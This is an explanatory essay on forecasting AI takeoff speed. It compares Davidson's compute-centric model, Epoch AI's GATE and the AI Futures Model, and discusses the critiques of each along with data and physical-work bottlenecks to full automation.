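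The last two rows come from a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises 10,000 such runs. Davidson gave each input a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value, and linked inputs he expected to move together, such as spending on software and spending on hardware. Removing the combinations that are inconsistent with existing AI systems lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs and the median takeoff to about 4 years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortened the takeoff by one more year.

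| Years from 20% to 100% | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all cognitive tasks | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Davidson's own beliefs, all cognitive tasks | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Simulation, AI research tasks | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Davidson's own beliefs, AI research tasks | 1 | 5 | 25 |

All the simulation's figures are conditional on full automation arriving before 2100. Takeoff is longer for research tasks because AI automates the first 20% of them earlier, but finishes automating both sets of tasks at about the same time.

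Davidson's beliefs are more spread out than the simulation's results because he adjusted for factors it left out. He added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because a sudden advance might carry AI across even a wide gap. Otherwise, he lengthened takeoff by about 30% to allow for delays in putting AI to use, moving people to new work and gathering data. The median hardly changed, but his 90th percentile rose from 12.5 years to 20. The three-year figure is therefore the middle of a range whose top is more than 60 times its bottom.

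### Why easier AGI means a faster takeoff

The training requirement for AGI affects takeoff more than any other input, including the gap. When Davidson reran the simulation with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the 90th percentile fell from 12.5 to 6.1.

This is partly because a low requirement leaves little room for a wide gap, and partly because AI crosses the gap faster. If AGI is easy, AI reaches the 20% mark while the largest training run still uses a tiny share of the world's chips. A developer can then increase training compute by buying or renting a larger share of existing chips, without waiting for better designs or new factories. If the other factors add 0.4 OOMs a year, a 4-OOM gap takes 10 years to cross if the share can't rise any further, 7.5 years if a larger share can supply 1 OOM, and 5 years if it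 can supply 2. A 2-OOM gap takes 2.5 years if a larger share can supply 1 OOM.

Davidson also concludes, conversely, that a long takeoff requires AGI to be very hard to develop. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he reports that he struggled to make the model produce a takeoff longer than ten years when the training requirement for AGI was below 10³⁸ FLOP. If ten years of fast progress beyond the 20% threshold still fall short of AGI, the gap must be wide, and he thought the threshold was already well beyond the AI of the time.

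### Requirements between the first task and the last

The gap fixes only two points, 20% and 100% automation. To run the simulation, Davidson also needed the compute for every other level, including the 6% that triggers wake-up. The published code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, places six points at fixed multiples of the gap and draws straight lines between them on a logarithmic scale. The code comes with a warning that it is a work in progress.

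| Share of cognitive tasks | OOMs below the AGI requirement | With a 4-OOM gap | With an 8-OOM gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³⁶ FLOP |
| 50% | 4/7 of the gap | 10³³·⁷ | 10³¹·⁴ |
| 20% | the gap | 10³² | 10²⁸ |
| 10% | 1.21 times the gap | 10³¹·¹ | 10²⁶·³ |
| 5% | 1.36 times the gap | 10³⁰·⁶ | 10²⁵·¹ |
| First tasks | 1.5 times the gap | 10³⁰ | 10²⁴ |

With a 4-OOM gap, wake-up comes at about 10³⁰·⁷ FLOP, so investment starts accelerating 1.3 OOMs below the point where takeoff begins. The distance from automating the first tasks to automating the last is always 1.5 times the gap, so it is 6 OOMs here and 12 OOMs when the gap is 8.

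Those 12 OOMs cause a problem because the largest training run Davidson knew of had used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, already more than the 10²⁴ that the first tasks need in the last column. On that curve, the AI of 2023 could have automated about 2% of cognitive tasks. The simulation discards any combination that puts this share above 1%, which limits the gap to about 7.8 OOMs when the requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP and about 4.4 OOMs when it is 10³¹ FLOP. Part of the fall in the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3 therefore depends on the shape of the curve below 20%, for which Davidson had little evidence.

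Davidson's stated views would make the limit tighter. In the full report, he expects the distance from about 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, but the code makes it less than half as large. If the two distances were equal, the distance from 1% to 100% would be twice the gap, and fitting it between 3 × 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP would limit the gap to at most 5.8 OOMs. A wider gap would require either an AGI requirement above 10³⁶ FLOP or a steeper start to automation than Davidson expected.

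One critic also found it odd that evidence about only the hardest tasks can make wake-up come earlier. For example, new evidence might show that these tasks need far more trial-and-error training than Davidson thought, so that AGI takes 10³⁹ FLOP while 20% of tasks still take 10³². The gap would then grow from 4 OOMs to 7. Because the model sets the curve's lower points as multiples of the gap, the requirement for 5% of tasks would fall from 10³⁰·⁶ to 10²⁹·⁵, and wake-up would come about two and a half years earlier.

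The critic rewrote the code so that the requirements for automating less than 20% of tasks didn't change. With the same new evidence, takeoff then lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. The critic also tested the opposite case, in which a single new technique takes AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, with the 20% threshold still at 10³² FLOP. Davidson's curve then delayed wake-up by three years and brought full automation forward by a little over one year. With the revised curve, full automation came 3.4 years earlier and the wake-up date didn't change. Takeoff lasted less than a year under both curves.

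Davidson replied that if tasks sit close together above 20%, they probably sit close together below it too. That is reasonable when the reason for the gap's width applies to all tasks, such as a general difference in how well AI suits different kinds of work, but it fits poorly when the reason applies only to the hardest tasks, as in both of the critic's examples. The effect on takeoff is moderate, a couple of years in a case where the gap is already wide. The effect on the dates of early automation, which could be checked first, is about as large.

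### Whether a slower takeoff brings AGI closer

Davidson concludes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner. With the AGI requirement fixed, widening the gap lowers the requirement for AI that can do 20% of the work. This weaker AI arrives earlier, so it has longer to attract money and speed up research. In the model, shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three years.

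The same effect explains much of the difference between his dates and Cotra's, because a high training requirement delays AGI less if much weaker AI can already help with research. For a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and a 4-OOM gap, Davidson gets full automation in 2044, while Cotra's model gives 2050 for transformative AI. For 10³⁹ FLOP and a 6-OOM gap, the dates are 2050 and 2062.

The critic accepted that this follows from the equations but denied that it tells people much about the world. Whatever makes takeoff slow may also change other inputs. For example, if firms struggle to fit AI into difficult work, the gap would widen, but unautomated tasks could also become a tighter bottleneck, and there could be less scope for replacing training with longer thinking. The critic kept the AGI requirement unchanged, set the gap to 7 OOMs, changed ρ for research from −0.5 to −1.25, and removed the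 option of longer thinking. Takeoff became slower and AGI arrived later. Much of this comes from the change in ρ, which reduces the maximum speed-up from automating half of research from 8-fold to 3.5-fold.

This doesn't refute Davidson's claim, which describes the effect of the gap alone. But someone who discovers that the last tasks are hard to automate has usually learned something about bottlenecks too, and they would have to enter both the gap and the bottlenecks into the model to see which has the larger effect.

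The critic raised a similar objection to the claim that takeoff can't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard. AI might automate a set of easy tasks and then stall for lack of good training data, which could make investors lose interest. Takeoff would then be long even though AGI's compute requirement was modest. Davidson's model assumes that investment never falls back like this after wake-up, which is partly why he found long takeoffs hard to produce.

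New kinds of work pose another difficulty, because Davidson's percentages cover only the tasks of 2020. He notes that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, with methods that were far from automating all of them. By the same measure, AI could do 100% of the tasks of 2020 and still leave people with plenty of new paid work.

Davidson suggested handling this within the model by choosing a lower ρ and counting new tasks in the AGI requirement. The critic objected that the requirement would then depend on when AGI arrives, which is what the model is supposed to predict. A user would need to forecast the new tasks before running the model. New tasks matter less if takeoff lasts three years than if it lasts twenty, because there is less time for them to appear. The model is therefore more self-consistent when it predicts a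 short takeoff, but this is not evidence that takeoff will be short.

### Arguments for later dates

Another reviewer, Kannegieter, accepted the basic loop of investment, automation and faster research but gave five reasons to expect it to run more slowly than Davidson's model predicts. One was a shortage of good data, which Davidson left out of the model. Another was that the methods of 2020 could not produce systems that apply abstract rules to unfamiliar situations, however much compute developers used.

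Part of the evidence for this came from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles. In November 2023 the best program solved 31% of them, while people averaged 84%. That evidence is now out of date, because Claude Opus 5 has scored 97.5% on the first version of the test (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). AI became able to solve the puzzles without a long pause in progress, though this doesn't show that 2020 methods would have been enough, since the model uses later ones.

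The reviewer also doubted that automating half of all tasks would double output, because firms adopt a machine when it is cheaper, even if it does the work slightly worse. For example, a bank would replace a trader who earns it $150,000 a year and costs $100,000 in salary with a cheaper program that earns $140,000. But in the simplified formula, if AI produces 7% less per task than people do, automating half the tasks still raises output 1.93-fold, only slightly less than 2-fold.

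More seriously, some displaced workers never find equally productive work. If half of the displaced workers drop out, the remaining tasks get only 1.5 times as much labour, and the smallest increase falls from 2-fold to 1.5-fold. That would slow the growth of the whole economy, but it would slow AI research less, because many people there would keep their jobs and do the parts that AI can't.

The reviewer also objected to how the model treats research done in parallel. When a field doubles its researchers, some of them duplicate each other's work, so progress less than doubles. The model accounts for this by raising research effort to the power 0.7, so twice the effort gives 1.6 times the progress. Davidson ranks this duplication third among the inputs that affect takeoff, after the AGI requirement and the gap. The reviewer preferred a power of about 0.1, citing economic studies, one of them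 by Besiroglu, with estimates from 0.02 to 0.2. Twice the effort would then give only 1.07 times the progress, and with Davidson's best guesses for everything else, the model would forecast full automation in 2045 instead of 2040.

A reader of the review answered that AI assistance often doesn't add parallel researchers. If AI writes the code and each researcher finishes in half the time, the researchers don't duplicate each other's work. This is convincing for AI that assists people, but less so for millions of AI researchers working in parallel. Davidson's model applies the same penalty to both. The same reader found that, with inputs that make AGI easier, the change delayed full automation by only two or three years.

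Finally, the reviewer pointed out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and estimated that a Chinese invasion would set chip technology back by about 20 months. Such a delay lengthens takeoff only if it comes after AI has reached the 20% mark, because an earlier delay moves both thresholds back together. Most of the reviewer's arguments are about when full automation arrives, so they are more direct support for a late arrival than for a long takeoff.

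### Delays in putting AI to use

The simulation has no lag between developing an AI system and deploying it. AI takes over a task as soon as it can do it and there are enough chips, and the people who did the task start on something else. This makes the predicted economic growth too fast, as Davidson says. Two years before full automation, the median doubling time of gross world product is 2.4 years, or growth of 33% a year. Five years before, it is 8.4 years, or about 9% a year.

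Adoption lags would also slow the growth of AI's abilities. If firms and laboratories take a year or two to start using weak AI, it contributes less to research and crossing the gap takes longer. But better AI may be easier to adopt, so the lag could shrink as AI improves, leaving less time between its earlier and later effects. Davidson expected short lags in AI research and chip production, where companies face fewer regulations and no wary customers. Since the feedback loop runs mainly through those two industries, slow adoption elsewhere would do little to stop it.

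Davidson gives a separate estimate for the rest of the economy in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. If AI remains under human control, he expects it to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years, but he expects firms to take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%. Adoption would be slower because new technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, workers and companies facing replacement will try to block AI, and people will be reluctant to hand over important decisions even to AI they have reason to trust.

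Davidson was not confident in the ten-year figure. Laboratories might keep their best systems for their own research and then release far more capable ones all at once, and those systems might be good at persuading regulators to allow their use. He gave a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became capable of taking power from humanity. He associates $3 trillion a year with automating 6% of cognitive tasks, the level at which investors in his model start increasing their spending on AI much faster.

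## Two later models: GATE and the AI Futures Model

Two models from 2025 handle Davidson's main inputs, the AGI requirement and the gap, differently. Epoch AI's GATE keeps a fixed requirement, taken from Cotra, and sets the gap as a fraction of the distance still to cover. The AI Futures Model has no fixed requirement and extrapolates the length of tasks AI can complete.

### How GATE maps compute to automation

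Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) in March 2025. Like Davidson's model, it simulates a loop of investment and automation, in which part of the extra output pays for more AI. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), puts all labour tasks in order of how much training AI needs to do them. AI then automates them in that order:

share automated = 10% + 90% × (log C − log C₀) ÷ (log T − log C₀)

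C is the effective compute of the largest training run, T is the amount needed to automate all tasks, and C₀ is the amount at which automation starts to rise. The share of tasks automated is 10% when C is below C₀ and 100% when C is above T. Between C₀ and T, every tenfold increase in compute automates the same additional share of tasks.

The central value of T is 10^36.5 FLOP, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. Epoch AI took these figures from Cotra's distribution, but the central value is about 2 OOMs above the middle of that distribution. A higher value could be reasonable because automating everything is harder than building transformative AI, though the paper doesn't give this reason. The units also differ, since Cotra assumed 2020 algorithms and GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025. If algorithms improved threefold a year in between, a requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP with 2020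 algorithms would be 2.4 OOMs lower in GATE's units, or about 10^34.1 FLOP.

The starting share of 10% includes work automated by older computers. Epoch AI chose it partly to match the share of world output that went to computing, about 0.1% by the 2000s. It also cites Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that automation changed the task content of production by about 10% between 1987 and 2017. Davidson credited the AI of 2023 with at most 1%, so 10% automation in GATE is a much weaker condition than 10% in his model.

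GATE also lets AI make up for less training by using more compute when it does a task. Up to 5 OOMs of extra running compute can replace 2.5 OOMs of training compute, so a task that needs ten times more training than the model has had takes a hundred times as much compute to run. This substitution lowers the training run needed for full automation from 10^36.5 to 10^34 FLOP, but it lowers C₀ by the same factor and leaves the gap unchanged.

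### The size of GATE's gap

Users set the gap through a parameter called the FLOP gap fraction, which is the distance from C₀ to T divided by the distance from the largest existing training run to T, both in OOMs. The largest run at the start of the simulation is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra. This is 10.8 OOMs below the central requirement, so the default fraction of 0.55 gives a gap of 5.9 OOMs.

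| Compute for full automation | Gap at a fraction of 0.4 | Gap at 0.55 | Gap at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 2.9 OOMs | 4.0 OOMs | 5.8 OOMs |
| 10^36.5 FLOP | 4.3 OOMs | 5.9 OOMs | 8.6 OOMs |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP | 6.1 OOMs | 8.4 OOMs | 12.2 OOMs |

GATE's default gap is larger than Davidson's best guess of 4 OOMs, partly because it starts at 10% automation. Measured from 20%, as Davidson's is, it is 5.3 OOMs. GATE's gap also ends later because its tasks include physical as well as cognitive work, according to Epoch AI's documentation.

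Epoch AI says it has only weak evidence for the fraction. It cites several studies, including Davidson's, that predict substantial automation over the next decade. It assumes that compute grows by 5 OOMs in a decade, which puts C₀ at about 10^30.5 FLOP. The gap is the distance from C₀ to T.

This estimate is sensitive to its assumptions about timing and growth. If AI started to automate more of the economy after five years instead of ten, the same method would give a gap of 8.3 OOMs. The assumed growth also looks too slow. At the fivefold yearly growth in Epoch AI's own trend for language models, physical compute would grow by 7 OOMs in a decade, which would shrink the gap to 3.8 OOMs. Threefold yearly algorithmic progress would add almost 5 OOMs more, and AI would then reach full automation before the decade was over. Growth may well slow, but the default depends on how much, and the documentation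 doesn't discuss this.

The ends of the range are rough too. For the low end, Epoch AI supposes that 2 OOMs of compute could take AI from insignificance to automating half the economy. It doubles this to 4 OOMs for the whole economy, then divides by the total distance of about 11 OOMs. For the high end, it supposes that automation starts to rise after only 2 more OOMs, which leaves 9 of the 11.

GATE is weak evidence that Cotra and Davidson were right, because it borrows many of its inputs from them. Its full-automation requirement comes from Cotra. The idea of the gap comes from Davidson, whose predictions also helped to set the gap's size. GATE also uses Carlsmith's brain estimate for the compute needed to run AI on the hardest tasks, and Davidson's figures for the returns to hardware research. Some of its contributors are also part of the wider debate. Erdil started the project, Besiroglu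 coordinated it, and Barnett worked on the parameter settings. GATE adds an account of how an economy might behave if the inputs it borrows were correct.

### Growth and investment in GATE

In GATE, a social planner makes all the investment decisions. The planner is an imaginary decision-maker, used in economic models, who chooses how much the world consumes and invests so as to make people as well off as possible over time. By default, the planner knows that AI will eventually automate every task. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation sooner is worth an enormous investment.

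Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Epoch AI estimated actual spending on computing hardware at roughly $200 billion a year, less than a hundredth of that. According to Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025), the simulated economy can gather enough compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to research. Its annual growth rises to between 2 and 20 times the recent average of about 3%.

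In GATE's default simulation, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI is able to do 30% of tasks, a point 4.6 OOMs before full automation on GATE's curve. For growth to exceed 30%, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, AI must be able to do 50% to 70% of tasks, which corresponds to 3.3 to 2.0 OOMs before full automation. A gap of nearly 6 OOMs is compatible with explosive growth in GATE because the planner spends enough to cross it quickly.

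Such growth can't last unless AI keeps taking on new tasks. GATE treats tasks as slightly poorer substitutes for one another than Davidson does, with ρ = −0.65. By the formula for the largest possible increase, unlimited AI on 30% of tasks raises effective labour 2.5-fold. If the stock of buildings and machines stays the same, output rises only 1.8-fold, slightly more than three years of 20% growth would produce. The high growth rates therefore also depend on investment in other capital.

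Potlogea and Ho consider some of the default results far too aggressive. They think it extremely unlikely that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, as the default simulation has it. To moderate the results, Epoch AI built three optional additions:

- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to automate.
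- Workers whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks.

With all three additions, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Explosive growth still arrives around the point of full automation. The restrictions on investment matter less than one might expect, since with the first two additions the planner still spends about 15% of world output on AI in the first year.

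### Objections to GATE

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, praised it but objected to its fixed value of ρ. The way people and AI complement each other may change as AI improves. AI that handles routine work can make an experienced employee more valuable, but later versions might supervise or replace that employee. Golub thought that many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changed over time or differed between industries. He also wanted a fuller discussion of new tasks, which GATE leaves out.

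His other main concern was the planner. Real companies compete, pay taxes, and ignore some of the benefits and harms they cause, so answering policy questions requires a model of their incentives. Ryan Greenblatt, another reviewer, judged GATE better than earlier models at representing how money from automation pays for new chip factories. This improves on Davidson's "hacky" investment rules, but it makes the unrealistic planner more important.

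Potlogea and Ho reply that people criticize GATE from both directions. Sceptics point to slow adoption, robotics and market power, all of which GATE omits. Some AI researchers complain that it leaves out rapid self-improvement through software. It also omits AI's effect on technology in general. Potlogea and Ho add that someone who keeps adding bottlenecks until the results look normal may be forcing the model to give the answer they want.

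This argument reasonably supports using GATE to explore possibilities, but it gives little reason to trust the numbers, since errors in opposite directions don't have to cancel. The investment figures, the clearest test so far, are wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Potlogea and Ho admit that they can't identify the main reason, though they take the discrepancy partly as a sign that the world invests too little. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* lists calibration with real-world data as work still to do.

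### Extrapolating task length instead of assuming a requirement

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. Eli Lifland, one of its creators, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the group saw a lack of good scenarios that follow events through to the end. In December 2025 the group released the AI Futures Model, which replaced the forecasting models behind the scenario.

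The AI Futures Model extrapolates METR's time horizons, an approach chosen over brain-based compute requirements. Nobody can check a brain-based requirement before AGI exists, but time horizons have a measured trend, and each new AI model adds a data point. If the trend speeds up or slows down, forecasters can see the change and revise their dates.

Compute still matters in the AI Futures Model because the horizon depends on effective compute. The forecaster chooses the horizon that AI would need to take over all of a laboratory's coding, then calculates when effective compute will be high enough to reach it, so the compute requirement is an output of the calculation rather than an input. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. If the necessary horizon is a working year of 2,000 hours, the gap is 4.9 OOMs at Whitfill and colleagues' rate of 2.2 OOMs for each tenfold increase in horizon.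 If it is ten working years, the gap is 7.1 OOMs.

Nobody knows which horizon is enough, so the new method replaces one uncertain threshold with another. It is still worthwhile for the early part of the forecast, where AI's measured abilities are better evidence than comparisons with the brain. It helps less with the later part, which depends on much more than the software tasks that METR mostly uses.

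### From automated coding to expert-level AI

The AI Futures Model tracks a series of milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | do all of AI research at least as well as the best human researchers |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | exceed the project's best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one |
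| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | match or outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Time horizons determine when the first milestone arrives. After that, coding no longer limits research, and progress depends on compute for experiments and on what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and better taste speeds up algorithmic progress, which adds more effective compute.

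The gap between Lifland's median dates for the first milestone and the last grew from one year in April 2025 to roughly three years in January 2026. In April 2025 his median for a superhuman coder, an earlier version of the Automated Coder, was 2030, and he added one year to get his median for TED-AI. By January 2026 his medians were around 2032 for an Automated Coder and the start of 2035 for TED-AI. The gap between medians is only a rough guide to how long the transition would take, because the scenarios where the Automated Coder arrives late may not be the ones where later progress is slow.

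These are Lifland's personal forecasts, and they differ from the simulation's results. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the group had moved its predicted dates later. The Guardian's headline was about a leading expert delaying the "possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that the articles contained substantial errors. It separates each model's output from "all-things-considered" forecasts, in which the forecasters adjust for factors the models leave out. In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier, partly because METR's time horizons had been growing faster than it had assumed.

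The interval from an Automated Coder to TED-AI starts and ends at different points from Davidson's gap. Coding at an AI laboratory is a tiny share of all cognitive work, but AI that could replace the whole coding staff could probably do many other jobs too. The Automated Coder might therefore arrive before or after Davidson's 20% mark. Davidson's AGI only has to match a human professional, while TED-AI has to match the top experts. Three years between the Automated Coder and TED-AI could therefore correspond to a takeoff of two years or six by Davidson's definition.

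The interval in years doesn't determine the amount of effective compute either. The table assumes that training compute continues to grow by 0.7 OOMs a year and that algorithmic progress adds 0.5 to 1.0 OOMs a year before AI speeds it up.

| Interval | Growth in effective compute with no speed-up | With algorithmic progress five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 to 1.7 OOMs | 3.2 to 5.7 OOMs |
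| 3 years | 3.6 to 5.1 OOMs | 9.6 to 17.1 OOMs |

A short interval could therefore mean either that TED-AI needs little more compute than an Automated Coder, or that AI adds a lot of effective compute by improving algorithms. The highest figures are hard to believe, since GATE's default caps further algorithmic progress at 4 OOMs. But the range is wide enough that we can't use the group's dates to confirm or refute a gap of 4 OOMs.

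### The dispute over accelerating horizons

The sharpest criticism is of the trend itself, and was first aimed at the models behind *AI 2027*. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon could take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the next takes 4.5, then 4.05, and infinitely many doublings take 50 months in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after about four years, whatever its starting length.

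A blogger known as titotal objected in June 2025 that this assumption drove the forecast much more than the data did. For example, going from a one-hour horizon to a working year takes 11 doublings, or 34 months on the accelerating curve. Starting from a one-minute horizon, which is 60 times shorter, takes almost 17 doublings but adds only about 7 months. With a constant doubling time of 5 months, it would add about two and a half years.

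Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, and in July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. He attributed the change to corrections to the model and to evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down. In November he moved his median to 2035 because of early results from the new AI Futures Model. That model gave later dates than its predecessor mainly because it projects less help from AI before coding is fully automated.

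The group still defends assuming some acceleration. People can finish projects of almost any length if they have enough time, so AI that matched them at everything would have an infinite horizon, whereas a horizon that doubles at a constant rate always stays finite. The trend therefore has to steepen at some point if AI is to reach full automation. The argument doesn't establish whether this happens at one-week tasks or at ten-year tasks, which are about 6 OOMs of effective compute apart at Whitfill and colleagues' rate.

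## Data and physical work

Training a model takes data as well as compute, and the last tasks AI learns may be those for which nobody has the data. The gap between partial and full automation could then last for years after compute becomes plentiful. When Erdil and Besiroglu set out the case for slow automation, they acknowledged that tasks might differ widely in the "computation, data or both" they require. The studies they cited in reply to that case estimate only the computation.

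### What the models assume about data

The formula Cotra used counts data points only to calculate the compute needed to train on them. She assumed that developers would have suitable data by the time they could afford to train on it, and said that a more exact forecast would lower her probabilities somewhat to account for the chance that they wouldn't. Davidson left data and training environments out of his model.

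Her formula requires far more experience than people could record. Her medium-horizon network needs about 650 billion years of it. If the world has 3.5 billion workers and each works 2,000 hours a year, they would need about 800 years to accumulate that much experience on the job. The table converts her estimates for older systems into years, counting a lifetime as 32 years, and adds a hypothetical recording project.

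| Source of experience | Years of experience |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's training text | 3,200 |
| 2,000 professionals, recorded for five years | 10,000 |
| AlphaStar's games of StarCraft | 320,000 |
| Cotra's medium-horizon network | 650 billion |

AlphaStar's developers could collect so much data because StarCraft is a computer program, and they could run many copies of it at once. The game is an example of an environment, which is anything a model can act in and get feedback from. Another example is a computer with broken software and a test that passes once the model has fixed it. Nobody has a program that lets a model practice running a hospital ward in this way.

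Running training environments also takes compute, which Cotra's formula leaves out. In the game-playing systems of 2020, running the game took about as much computation as running the model, which would add only 0.3 OOMs. But if an accurate simulation of physical work took 1,000 times as much computation as the model inside it, the training requirement for those tasks would rise by 3 OOMs, while the requirement for writing text would stay the same. A shortage of data for the hardest tasks can therefore create a gap in compute requirements that neither Cotra nor Davidson counted.

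### The supply of text and code

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. Developers may need more data of the same kind (quantity), better examples of the same skills (quality) or examples of skills missing from their data (coverage).

The quantity of data is the easiest to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that there are up to about 10¹⁵ usable tokens of public human text. At the Chinchilla scaling law's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 5 × 10¹³ parameters, which would take 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP to train. This is 600 times the compute used to train Grok 4, or about four years of growth at the recent rate of fivefold per year.

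Whether this is enough depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year from 2020 to 2029, the run would be equivalent to about 6 × 10³³ FLOP in Davidson's units, well past his 20% mark of 10³² but about 2 OOMs short of his requirement for AGI. Text would therefore run out between the two. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the same run would be equivalent to more than 10³⁸ FLOP, and there would be enough text to reach the AGI requirement. Both figures are generous, because much of the stock of text is poor writing. According to Forethought, limits on quantity and quality already reduce what developers gain from larger text-prediction runs.

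Data coverage matters more for the gap between partial and full automation. The work that Cotra expected short-horizon networks to take over first mostly leaves records anyway. Companies record customer service calls, for example, and programmers publish their code. In 2020, Microsoft trained a code-completion model on 1.2 billion lines of code that had been written for other purposes. A computer can also check code quickly by running it. By contrast, it takes months to find out whether a reorganization was a good idea, and even then nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

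### Records of long projects

Some critics of short timelines expect progress to stall for lack of long-form data. A published paper or a finished program shows little of the failed attempts, discarded drafts and meetings that led to it, so training on finished work gives a model few examples of the process. Most training documents are also short, a few thousand tokens, while the notes, code and messages from a six-month project could easily exceed a million. On this view, a model trained on short documents won't learn to manage a long project, just as a model trained only on three-word phrases wouldn't learn to write a good paragraph.

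Progress so far is evidence against a strong version of the critics' argument. METR's time horizon rose from one hour to about 12 hours between February 2025 and February 2026. Forethought credits reinforcement learning with keeping up the overall pace of progress in 2025 despite the limited supply of high-quality internet text. The critics could still be right about longer projects, or about work whose results are harder to check than software.

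Developers can buy some of the missing data. A developer that spends $10 billion on a training run could spend another $1 billion to hire 2,000 professionals at $100,000 a year for five years, who could record 120,000 month-long projects. Cotra's genome-sized model needs 2 × 10¹⁰ data points, so if each had to be a month-long project, the recordings would fall short by 5 OOMs. They would be much more useful as a supplement for a model that had already learned most of what it needed from text. An environment is more useful still, because a model can attempt the same task thousands of times, whereas a recording shows one attempt.

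Developers have started to pay for expert demonstrations and training environments. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and notes that Scale AI, a data-labelling company, has moved from crowdsourced workers to credentialed experts. It also mentions Mechanize, a startup that turns real software systems into training environments. Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett, who are all participants in this debate, founded Mechanize in 2025 and now work on supplying training tasks.

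One commenter on *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, a forum post, doubted that developers would ever have so many chips that their main problem was inventing hard enough tasks. The commenter argued that new datasets had usually been available by the time models mastered the old ones, and that in reinforcement learning more compute meant more data. This holds for games but less well for office work, where somebody has to build the task and decide what counts as success before a model can train on it.

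The number of environments developers need depends on how much training on one task improves performance on others. Forethought judges that this transfer still seems fairly limited for reinforcement learning. If it stays limited, even automating AI research might require data for most of the separate tasks researchers do. Automating an economy with thousands of occupations would require far more data, and collecting it would be least worthwhile for the rarest jobs.

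### Data that AI makes for itself

AI could also write its own training data, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Forethought reports that synthetic data is often less effective than human data, and that training on synthetic data alone often gives worse results than mixing in some human data. Models learned about current methods from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. A handful of papers about a new method invented by AI won't replace all of that, so AI would have to write a large and varied collection of examples.

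Training data also becomes harder to improve once AI matches the best people at a task. Until then, developers can filter out poor examples or pay experts for good ones. After that, AI has to produce examples better than any that exist. It can do this by thinking for a long time about each demonstration, or by setting itself problems, since making a hard problem and checking an answer is often easier than finding the answer. The second method works well in mathematics and programming, but a sales strategy has to be tested on customers, and a repair to an old boiler has to be tested on the boiler.

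Forethought concludes that these difficulties would slow AI's improvement of its own software without stopping it from accelerating, because they would lengthen each advance by about the same proportion. Suppose that four successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If the data problem makes each take 50% longer, the total rises from 22.5 months to about 34, but each advance still takes half as long as the one before. The conclusion depends on the proportional slowdown staying constant. If the advances took 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as long, each would take 24 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought expects the whole process to take no more than about twice as long, but this is a judgement, since nobody has measured how the slowdown changes from one advance to the next.

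### Physical work

Jobs that people can do from home account for about 46% of US wages, according to a study cited in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025). Erdil estimates that such work is worth about $20 trillion a year worldwide, two-fifths of the $50 trillion that the world's workers earn. So AI could automate every remote job and still leave more than half of paid work to people, much of it physical. Erdil and Besiroglu named general-purpose robotics as a plausible reason for automation to be slow.

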